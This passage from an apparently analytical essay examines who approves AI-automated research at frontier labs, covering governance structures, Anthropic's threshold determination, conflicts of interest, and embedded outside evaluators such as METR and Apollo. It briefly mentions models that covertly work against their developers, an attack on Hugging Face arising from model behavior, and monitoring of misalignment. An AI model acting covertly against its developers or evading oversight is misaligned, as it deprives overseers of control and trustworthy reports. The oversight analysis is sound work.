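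The percentages for five and ten approvers also assume that the approvers err independently, meaning that one regulator's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains why this is rarely true even of people who never speak to each other. They see the same evidence and use the same concepts and methods, so a misleading report misleads them all. If five regulators all followed one evaluator's finding, a bad project would pass 10% of the time whether the rule required one approval or five.

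Partial correlation is nearly as damaging to unanimity. Suppose the five regulators rely on the same report half the time and judge independently the other half. With one approval needed, a bad project passes about 25% of the time instead of 41%, so correlation weakens the unilateralist's curse. With five approvals needed, it passes about 5% of the time instead of 0.001%, so correlation removes most of the protection the extra approvals seemed to offer. This matters for AI because the evidence about a new model comes largely from its developer, however many governments read it.

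### What the models leave out

Some approvers know more than others, and the best-informed may be the least impartial. Suppose a developer's experts would wrongly approve 5% of bad projects and a regulator's staff 30%. Replacing the experts with the staff would let more bad projects through. Requiring both groups to approve would let through only 1.5% of bad projects if their errors were independent. But if they wrongly rejected good projects at the same rates, requiring both approvals would also block about a third of the good ones.

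The models also treat r as a number that somebody could find out. At FAR.AI's October event, Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions for going ahead with RSI. The suggestions ranged from fixing cyber vulnerabilities to ensuring the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. He thinks the members differed so much because they were imagining different outcomes. Two honest approvers could disagree for the same reason, and averaging their votes would not show which outcome to expect.

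Treating approval as a single yes or no leaves out the harms and benefits of delay. Sah and Stiglitz acknowledge that more layers of review take more time, which their basic model ignores. Ten approvers who each took a month, one after another, would need ten months. At the pace Anthropic automated its research in 2026, the last approver could be judging a very different operation from the one the first examined. But delay also gives safety research time to catch up, which is the only reason to slow down in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

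Finally, the unilateralist's curse describes people who mean well, and Sah and Stiglitz set incentives aside. With ten exposed parties and a true r of 3/4, a developer seeking consent from an impartial body would have to persuade it that r was below 1/10, and would have a strong motive to try. Firms can also conceal their progress. Fudenberg and Koh find that at intermediate risk, mutual restraint collapses if internal models stay hidden for long enough, because a firm can build a lead before its rival responds. Approvers may mislead too, for instance by refusing a safe project to hold back a competitor. States that use their veto in the UN Security Council often appeal to the common good, as Bostrom and colleagues note, and the other members can't easily tell whether they are sincere.

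## Who approves automated AI research inside the companies today?

Under the published safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, senior managers decide whether a model is safe enough to do more AI research. Boards, trusts and special committees mostly hear about the decision afterwards, although some can reverse it or replace the people who made it. The frameworks tie approval to a model or a periodic risk review rather than to each self-improvement step, so agents can take over more of the work between approvals.

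### Anthropic's two signatures

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), last revised on July 8, is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Every three to six months, the company's own experts assess how dangerous its models are and draft a Risk Report. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft, and trusted outsiders usually comment on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company's development and deployment plans can go ahead.

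Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer runs the policy, approves decisions about models and settles disputes about what the policy means. The officer can formally refuse approval as well as advise, but the policy doesn't specify who appoints or dismisses the officer, or what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A co-founder is harder to overrule or remove than a compliance manager, but also has much more to gain from the company's success.

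After deciding, the two officers send their decision and the report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that Anthropic created to hold the company to its public mission. Usually neither body has to agree, but both must approve the report if the decision relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other developers' models already pose. This requirement gives them real power over the reasoning most likely to draw careful developers into a race. However, management writes the case for going ahead, so it has a lot of influence over whether the requirement applies. If management argued instead that the risk was low in absolute terms, the two officers' approval would be enough.

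Internal deployment gets less scrutiny than release. A Risk Report covers every public model, but it covers an internal model only if Anthropic determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones, either from misalignment or from automated research. A model doing large-scale, fully autonomous research always meets this test. If Anthropic makes this determination between reports, it has 30 days to publish an analysis and can use the model in the meantime. The next report must explain how managers made the decision and whether it still looks reasonable. In August 2026 none of the work that Anthropic measured was fully autonomous, so the company could automate much more of its research before full autonomy required a report to cover an internal model.

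Anthropic's managers had less discretion before February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, describes how the earlier policy matched each level of capability with the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable, and committed the company to pausing if it fell short. Anthropic then dropped the pledge. One executive said it made little sense to bind the company alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, but it is no longer committed to pausing when it crosses a capability threshold without the matching safeguards.

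Anthropic still commits to delay under some conditions. If it has or will soon have a model that crosses its threshold for automated research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will hold back until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors at the same level have good safety measures, it will also delay to match those measures. Both commitments depend on how Anthropic judges its competitors, and the company concedes that it will often lack the information to be sure.

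### What the board and the Trust can do

Before the stock market listing, Anthropic's board had seven seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, lists Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei, elected by the common shareholders, and Yasmin Razavi, elected by the preferred shareholders. The Trust had the power to fill the other four seats. Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan held three of them, and the fourth was vacant. With only six directors, the Trust's three could have all voted against a plan of the chief executive's and still lost, because he could break a tie.

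According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Trust keeps its power to elect and remove most of the directors after the listing, through a special class of shares. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company and to bring expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. As loops points out, the agreement that governs the Trust is not public.

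A trust adds a group of people who can replace the managers and whose own wealth does not depend on the decision. Since April, Anthropic's trustees have also been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and they must approve the choice of reviewers. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article carried by the Swiss magazine Bilanz, reports that the Trust can stop company decisions. But under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the Trust has a direct veto only when marginal risk is central to the argument.

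In other cases the trustees would have to work through the board. Suppose the chief executive wants to start a training run that AI agents designed, and the trustees object. They would have to persuade or replace their directors, and the directors would then have to overrule or dismiss the chief executive. A large run lasts months, so there might be time to stop it. But if the chief executive decided to give agents wider access to the company's systems, the agents would have that access for days or weeks before the trustees could act.

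The Trust may not have final authority either. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's first public filing, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, though it would gain control once enough founders had left. He also thinks it looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". If so, it is better suited to judging whether managers followed a proper process than to judging whether a particular model is safe.

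### OpenAI's advisers and its safety committee

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework made AI self-improvement one of three categories of severe risk that the company tracks, alongside cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. A model would reach the "High" level if it gave every OpenAI researcher as much help, relative to how they worked in 2024, as a very good mid-career research engineer would. The "Critical" level meant fully automated AI research. One sign would be models improving by a generation in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, sustained for several months. At that level, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

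Anthropic's equivalent threshold requires only a doubling of the pace. The two companies use different baselines, but a threefold acceleration could plausibly cross Anthropic's threshold without reaching OpenAI's Critical level. Internal approvers at the two companies could therefore have different duties when they see similar evidence.

At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and recommended safeguards. The company's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a delegate, appointed the group's members and could reject its recommendations or decide without waiting for them. The framework covered important agents that the company used only internally, as well as public releases. The board's Safety and Security Committee could ask for information and review leadership's decisions, and the board could reverse them.

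The committee gained a stronger position in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who could have opposed the change, set conditions for not doing so. The committee now belongs to the Foundation. It can require safeguards or halt a release, even one that the company's own thresholds would allow. Its chair at the time, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sat on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

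This is a power to object, and unlike Anthropic's policy, it rests on promises to public officials who can take the company, OpenAI, to court. But the conditions mention halting releases explicitly and internal research only by implication. The Foundation appoints and removes the company's directors, yet the two boards had almost the same members when the agreement took effect. Because the committee can object to its colleagues' decisions, it is more independent than the Safety Advisory Group, but less independent than the formal separation between the two organizations suggests.

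OpenAI's history also shows that a formal power can have little practical effect. On November 17, 2023, its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, because he had not been "consistently candid" with it. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that he returned four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had removed him left. The board had the legal authority to dismiss him, but it could not run the company without the staff who wanted him back. Anthropic's trustees could face the same difficulty if they ever used their power to replace directors.

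### Google DeepMind and the others

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels, including levels for accelerating and fully automating AI research. When a model reaches one of these levels, staff must write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal governance body must find it adequate before the company releases the model. The September 2025 version extended this requirement to large-scale internal deployments. Of the three frameworks, DeepMind's is therefore the clearest about approval for internal use, at least once a model has reached a critical level.

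However, the body that gives the consent is part of the company. An earlier version of the framework named several internal councils, including the AGI Safety Council, which co-founder Shane Legg leads. Google DeepMind has no equivalent of Anthropic's Trust or OpenAI's Foundation. It is part of Alphabet, whose founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a majority of the shareholder votes.

| Body | Can it refuse? | Who chooses its members? | Does internal research use need its consent? |
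|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes | The board chooses the chief executive; the policy is silent on the officer | Yes, where the policy applies |
| Anthropic's board | Yes, by overruling management | The Trust elects a majority; shareholders elect the rest | Only if marginal risk is central |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | In one case directly; otherwise by replacing directors | The trustees choose their successors | Only if marginal risk is central |
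| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | No, it advises | The company's leadership | No |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Yes, it can halt a release | The Foundation's board | No; its power to object is less explicit here |
| Google DeepMind's internal councils | Yes | Management | Yes, for large-scale use above a critical level |

Other developers had fewer written criteria for approving automated AI research. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but had no category for self-improvement, so using AI to speed up the company's own research would not by itself have triggered a review. xAI's August 2025 framework covered malicious use and loss of control, and assigned responsibility for particular risks to designated employees. In China, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a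 framework in July 2025 that listed uncontrolled autonomous AI research among the risks to measure. It set "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" at which a developer should suspend work. On paper, the Shanghai laboratory's approach to self-improvement was closer to those of Anthropic and OpenAI than Meta's was.

### How Anthropic decided that it had crossed its threshold

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The announcement came in an amendment to its S-1, the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. It is the best available example of how a developer judges whether it has met such a threshold.

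Anthropic would reach the threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it were to "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate. The normal rate is the fastest that Anthropic achieved over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research. If a normal year brought a ninefold gain from computing power and better algorithms combined, a year at twice that rate would bring an 81-fold gain. The second condition also requires that automation plausibly explain much of the increase and that even faster progress seem likely to follow.

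The company had found this hard to judge all year. In February it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". In July it redefined the threshold so that steady or slowing overall progress would not count as crossing it, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. The August Risk Report put the acceleration below a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, though most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned against that view.

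Anthropic changed the wording of its prospectus quickly as the listing approached. On October 26 it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2 it added that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Four days later, Ajeya Cotra argued from METR's public findings, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report. By November 10 Anthropic agreed that it had met the threshold, though for a different reason. Zinner reported that it based the determination on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what its current models had already shown.

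The filing attributes the decision only to "we". Under the policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer decides questions of interpretation, and the officer and the chief executive make the final decision on risk assessments, so they probably made this decision too. No outside body had to confirm it, and outsiders cannot fully check it because the filing does not identify the future models or estimate how much they will speed up the work. METR, which had seen much more, reported that the evidence allowed several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic had redacted most of what METR found most informative.

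A forecast was still a reasonable basis for the decision. Benchmark results come after the research that produced them, so a company that waited for proof would always apply its safeguards late. However, a forecast is easier to adjust than a measurement, in either direction.

Meeting the threshold did not stop any work, and Anthropic's policy does not require a pause or an additional approver. It calls for ambitious security projects, systematic tests of the models' behavior, stronger testing of safeguards, and an "eyes on everything" system that logs all critical AI development and uses AI to search the logs for threats. Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but it had already said it "cannot commit to following" them alone.

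It is unclear which of the policy's duties now apply. Some of the strongest, including mandatory outside review of heavily redacted reports and the commitment to delay when in the lead, depend on a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold. The company as a whole had met the threshold, but a day before the filing Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not, though it called this assessment uncertain. Anthropic said it was evaluating the implications and would report further. Under its policy, the officer who interprets them also helps to approve the work.

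### What a stock market listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, after an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). In many companies, a listing would let outside shareholders vote out cautious directors. Anthropic's founders prevented that by creating a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. Public investors therefore cannot outvote the founders, even if the founders become less cautious.

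The financial pressure comes from other sources. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, and he reads its business plan as depending on recursive self-improvement, without which it expects to lose to its rivals. If he is right, refusing a major training run would threaten the plan that investors had just paid for. Some of those investors also supply computing equipment. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Google invested about $10 billion around the listing and Broadcom about $1 billion. Such suppliers gain when a developer trains more models, although Anthropic has a class of non-voting shares held mainly by these partners.

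As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' financial interests against its mission and the interests of people affected by its conduct. This duty protects directors who turn down profitable work for safety reasons. It gives the affected people little protection, because under Delaware law only shareholders can sue over how directors balance these interests. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

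A listing also clearly helps outsiders, because directors and officers who sign a registration statement can be liable to investors if it misleads them. This gives the company a strong reason to disclose anything that might matter. Zinner found no separate announcement of the November determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The public learned of it because Anthropic was selling shares. But securities law protects investors from losing money through false information, so a company can comply by describing a danger accurately while continuing the work that creates it.

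### The case for letting developers approve their own work

The first argument for self-approval is that a developer knows its own research best. To decide whether AI had doubled the pace of progress, Anthropic had to estimate how fast it would have advanced without AI, which required detailed knowledge of its failed experiments, its staff and its use of computing power. People with full access to that evidence still disagreed. A regulator working from a summary would probably make more mistakes, and could either overestimate or underestimate AI's effect.

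Quick decisions matter more as research accelerates. If the pace of progress has doubled, as much happens during a three-month review as used to happen in six months. Developers can act within hours when something looks wrong, as OpenAI did in August when it restricted work on Astra. Only the developer controls the computers, so its engineers would have to carry out even a government order to stop a run.

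Keeping the decision inside the company also limits the spread of dangerous knowledge. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If approvers need to see the methods that make self-improvement work, each additional approver could leak them, and an outside review meant to slow the race could instead help a less careful competitor catch up.

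Finally, a cautious developer may reduce the total risk by showing others how to work safely. Anthropic's chief executive argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the danger depends heavily on the choices of those who build AI, and that rivals copy good practices to compete for staff and customers. He writes that the company has given up revenue and some of its lead for its mission, and that "we would stop" if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. A developer that meant this and judged the danger correctly would refuse the most dangerous projects without anyone forcing it to.

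These are good reasons to give a developer a say, but most of them don't justify making its consent sufficient. A company that needs outside permission to start a run can still keep the power to stop it immediately. Its experts can write the assessment while others make the decision. Speed matters most in emergencies and in the many small daily choices about what agents may do, and less for a run that takes months to prepare and months to complete. Secrecy is also a limited reason to exclude outsiders, since Anthropic's policy already requires it to share complete Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, and a handful of vetted officials would add little to that number.

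Anthropic currently approves its own automated AI research, but its policy describes governance by third parties as the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations. Those third parties would decide which developers must make a safety case and whether it is adequate. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that recursive self-improvement must be pursued "very carefully, if at all", and in November he proposed legal speed limits to prevent it from running its full course. Until legislators adopt such limits, Anthropic's policy leaves most of these decisions to Amodei and one other officer.

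## Can a company judge its own case fairly?

A company can judge its own case correctly, but outsiders learn little from its approval if it would probably have approved the work anyway. In 2026, METR reviewed two of Anthropic's verdicts on its own automated research. Both times it agreed that the risk was low but found fault with how the company had argued or presented its case. Those faults could arise without anyone lying, because people who judge risk honestly can still lean towards the answer that suits them.

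### What pulls on the people who approve

The two people who approve Anthropic's risk assessments, Amodei and Sam McCandlish, both helped to found the company. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) identifies McCandlish as the current Responsible Scaling Officer. Many of their staff also own shares or expect to, since stock starts to vest after six months. Shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, however much harm a model does to other people, so they bear only a small part of the worst outcomes.

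Money can also distort the estimate of risk. In Conitzer's game, a developer refuses to go ahead if the expected harm to itself is 1.2 times the benefit. If wishful thinking leads it to underestimate that harm by a quarter, it calculates a ratio of 0.9 and goes ahead, so self-interest no longer protects even the developer. The distortion can also run the other way, because a company selling shares may gain if investors believe its AI is speeding up its research.

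Executives would still fear rivals even if they all gave up their shares. Someone who expects a less careful company to achieve AI self-improvement first can see approving it as the responsible choice. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, said it "sometimes feels like there's maybe excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", and that this can help justify pushing ahead, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

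Loyalty makes it hard to tell colleagues that their project must stop. The people who worry most may leave, which warns the public but also removes skeptics from internal discussions. Fortune (2026) counted Coxon's departure as at least the fifth notable exit or mass statement over safety at the frontier developers since 2023.

Finally, the company writes the threshold, chooses the test, interprets the result and words the verdict, and each step leaves room for judgment. METR estimated in its main analysis that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times their earlier rate. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of those alternatives fit the data about equally well, as Brinsa reports. An analyst could therefore get a figure above or below Anthropic's threshold of 2 without making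 a mistake, and one who hopes for a particular answer may stop checking when it appears.

### What METR found in Anthropic's reports

In a February report, Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research as "very low", based partly on a survey of staff who used the model. In May, METR (2026) objected that the survey's sample was too small, its answer options too coarse and its framing poor. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before automating all of it. METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but would probably have rejected it on the report's evidence alone.

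The public version of the August report said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and said it was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, whose own figure was 1.97, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", according to Brinsa.

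The public wording therefore understated the acceleration, or at least how close the company thought it was to the threshold, though it was literally consistent with the central estimate. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Readers of the August report did not learn this until November.

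A conflict of interest isn't needed to explain a low estimate, because people who would not profit from Anthropic's shares made the same kind of error. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The conflict is more relevant to the wording, because Anthropic had the more uncertain version and gave the public the firmer one.

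### Rules that changed as models approached them

In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4 under a stricter security standard, Anthropic narrowed that standard. Its security no longer had to stop the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, by insiders who already had access to the systems that process them. Greenblatt objected to weakening the standard at the last minute. In July 2026, Anthropic made its threshold for automated research harder to reach. The change took effect a week before the date on which METR judged that Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold. Even so, Cotra noted that by early November the company was warning investors that it "may imminently meet" the revised threshold.

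Companies have good reasons to revise such rules. They wrote the early thresholds before anyone had seen the models those thresholds would apply to, and some proved impossible to measure. But outsiders have trouble telling whether a company is correcting a bad rule or escaping a good one. A company could make this easier by applying each change only to models it has not yet begun to train, unless the change makes the rule stricter.

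A company can fall short of a promise about resources without changing any rule. In mid-2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing power to its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI much more capable than people. The team received only 1% to 2%, according to Tech Brew's summary of a New Yorker investigation.

Some frameworks also let a company loosen its safeguards if a rival goes ahead without similar ones. OpenAI's April 2025 framework let the company adjust its requirements if another developer released a system with high-risk capabilities and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm that this had happened, acknowledge the change publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Its safeguards also had to remain more protective than the rival's. Anthropic's argument from marginal risk is similar.

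As in Conitzer's game, this reasoning is sound only if a second system adds little to the danger. The company invoking the clause has to judge this just after a competitor has overtaken it. Even if every company applied such a clause in good faith, each could relax its safeguards until they were only slightly better than those of the least careful developer.

### Why Coxon and Robinson resigned

Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, accused both companies of focusing on beating each other, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested, though he kept his equity in OpenAI. Giving up the Anthropic shares makes his warning harder to dismiss as promotion for the company.

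However, his evidence is about incentives, not misconduct. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that a company that feels it must race might in the future take shortcuts or "skip steps in the oversight process".

Anthropic's people did not dispute that the danger was serious. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, personally estimated the risk of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, though he judged current models low-risk. The following weekend, Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown, in which he gave two other reasons, the acceleration of AI research and the attack on Hugging Face.

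David Robinson had been at OpenAI much longer, for three and a half years, and had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches. In an October essay in The Atlantic, he wrote that the company's sprint from launch to launch left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule. OpenAI releases systems, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson as saying that this approach "guarantees periodic failures". He added that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable.

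OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. It had also delayed a model release over safety concerns, according to Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026), so it did not always put the launch schedule first. But Robinson's criticism applies especially to self-improvement. Trial and error works only if people notice a failure and can undo it, and a flaw in a model that helps build its successor may spread before anyone finds it.

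### What drug trials show about a sponsor's influence

Researchers have measured this kind of bias much better in medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues for the medical research network Cochrane, covered 75 papers that compared manufacturer-sponsored drug and device studies with studies that had other sponsors. The manufacturers' studies reported favorable efficacy results 1.27 times as often (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 50 of every 100 other studies reported favorable results, about 64 of every 100 manufacturer-sponsored studies would. The manufacturers' studies also reached favorable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). There was too little evidence on harms to show whether the two groups differed.

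The sponsored studies did as well as the others on most standard measures of quality, and better at blinding (keeping patients or researchers from knowing who receives which treatment), so poor technique did not explain the gap. But their conclusions agreed less often with their own results. A sponsor can also test its drug against a weak alternative or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. An AI developer has similar choices when it picks the baseline for normal progress, selects the benchmarks and redacts the report.

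The size of the effect in medicine can't be applied to AI self-improvement. Nobody has a comparable set of independent studies of AI self-improvement, and some of the medical gap may exist because manufacturers test products that are more likely to work. A drug company also nearly always wants a favorable result, whereas an AI developer may gain from either a high or a low estimate of how much AI speeds up its own research.

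In another respect, the comparison understates the problem with AI developers. A drug company that sponsors a trial must still persuade a regulator to approve the drug, but a developer that assesses its own automated research also approves it, so any bias in the evidence directly affects the decision.

### Karpf's case against Amodei

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, accepts that Amodei believes what he writes. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that sincerity is not enough, because good intentions are "easily warped in utterly predictable ways". When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares on the promise of a $30 trillion market. Karpf thinks Amodei put his commercial ambitions ahead of his worry, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public".

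Karpf also objects to the plan itself. He argues that each of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. Governments would require other developers to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already uses. Amodei notes that banks have supervisors on their premises, but Karpf answers that they are there because the government requires it. He compares evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse.

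Anthropic's defenders can reply that a company trying to deceive the public would be unlikely to act as Anthropic has. Amodei asked governments to impose binding rules on the whole industry, including his own company. The company's August report raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters meant to catch dangerous use, as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company with revealing "rather alarming" information that it did not have to disclose, but only on the assumption that it did not leave out the worst.

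Anthropic has also let outsiders review and criticize it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined another part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. It redacted much more in November, but it had first granted what METR called "unprecedented" access to internal data. Brinsa reports that McCandlish defended the November redactions as protecting commercial secrets, but conceded that they left outsiders less able to verify METR's findings.

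These replies are strong evidence against bad faith, but Karpf had already granted that Amodei was sincere. They are a weaker answer to Karpf's point about power, since Anthropic chose what to disclose and could choose differently next time. A company's request to be regulated is most convincing when the rule would put it at a disadvantage. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which makes it easier for a leading company to support. Karpf gives good reasons for not leaving the pace to Amodei, but the benefit to Anthropic doesn't show that a government should reject the proposals.

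### Remedies for bad faith and for honest bias

A company acts in bad faith when its leaders know the risk is higher than they say. Penalties can deter this if investigators can find the evidence. For that, they need records that the company cannot secretly alter, protection for employees who report what they know, and the power to demand documents. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic to learn what the company knows and really thinks. A subpoena would reveal a false statement much more reliably than a voluntary report.

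Penalties do little to prevent honest bias, because people who believe their own estimate don't expect to be punished for it. It works better to limit their choices before they know the answer. Medical journals and regulators require researchers to register many trials in advance and name the outcome they will measure. Before measuring a new model, a developer could similarly publish its baseline, its benchmarks and the result that would count as crossing a threshold. It could also publish the whole range of plausible estimates, which would have prevented the August problem, and keep a public record of how earlier forecasts turned out.

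Fixed tests cannot settle every case, so someone will have to use judgment. When a judge has a conflict of interest, courts give the case to another judge. If nearly all of a company's senior staff own its shares, it has few people without a financial stake who could take over the decision. Outsiders who depend on the company for pay, access or future jobs may also be partly biased in its favor.

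Fear of a rival needs a different remedy, because an honest manager who owns no shares can still approve a dangerous run to stay ahead of a less careful company. If the fear is exaggerated, better information about the rival would help. If it is justified, the manager needs a rule that also binds the rival, which no company can impose alone.

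## Do outside evaluators inside a company make its approval credible?

Outside evaluators make a company's account of its own research easier to believe, because someone other than its staff and shareholders has looked at the evidence. They add much less credibility to its approval of that research. Under the agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI made in autumn 2026, the company gives the evaluators access, can withhold some of what they find from the public, and still makes the decision.

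### The agreements of autumn 2026

Until recently, outsiders often tested only a finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the behavior behind the attack on Hugging Face, because that behavior arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behavior, therefore wanted evaluators to have the same access as employees.

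In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outsiders ongoing access so they could check whether it kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started. The company gave six METR employees equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use internal systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the consultancy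 Accenture, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. On November 16, the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced separate agreements with four organizations, each with its own task.

| Evaluator | What it examines | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, safety practices and training processes | Its conclusions, with any redactions Anthropic requires |
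| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Two reports, after redactions; nothing learned only from talking to staff unless OpenAI confirms it |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run; later, its monitoring systems | Its findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
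| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A report on released models only, after redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Some findings as the work goes on; its main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

The non-profit Transluce has described its terms in the most detail. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's staff have six weeks from early December with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' unedited reasoning and many transcripts from earlier training and tests. OpenAI had to approve each person on the team and decides whether to grant more access. Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

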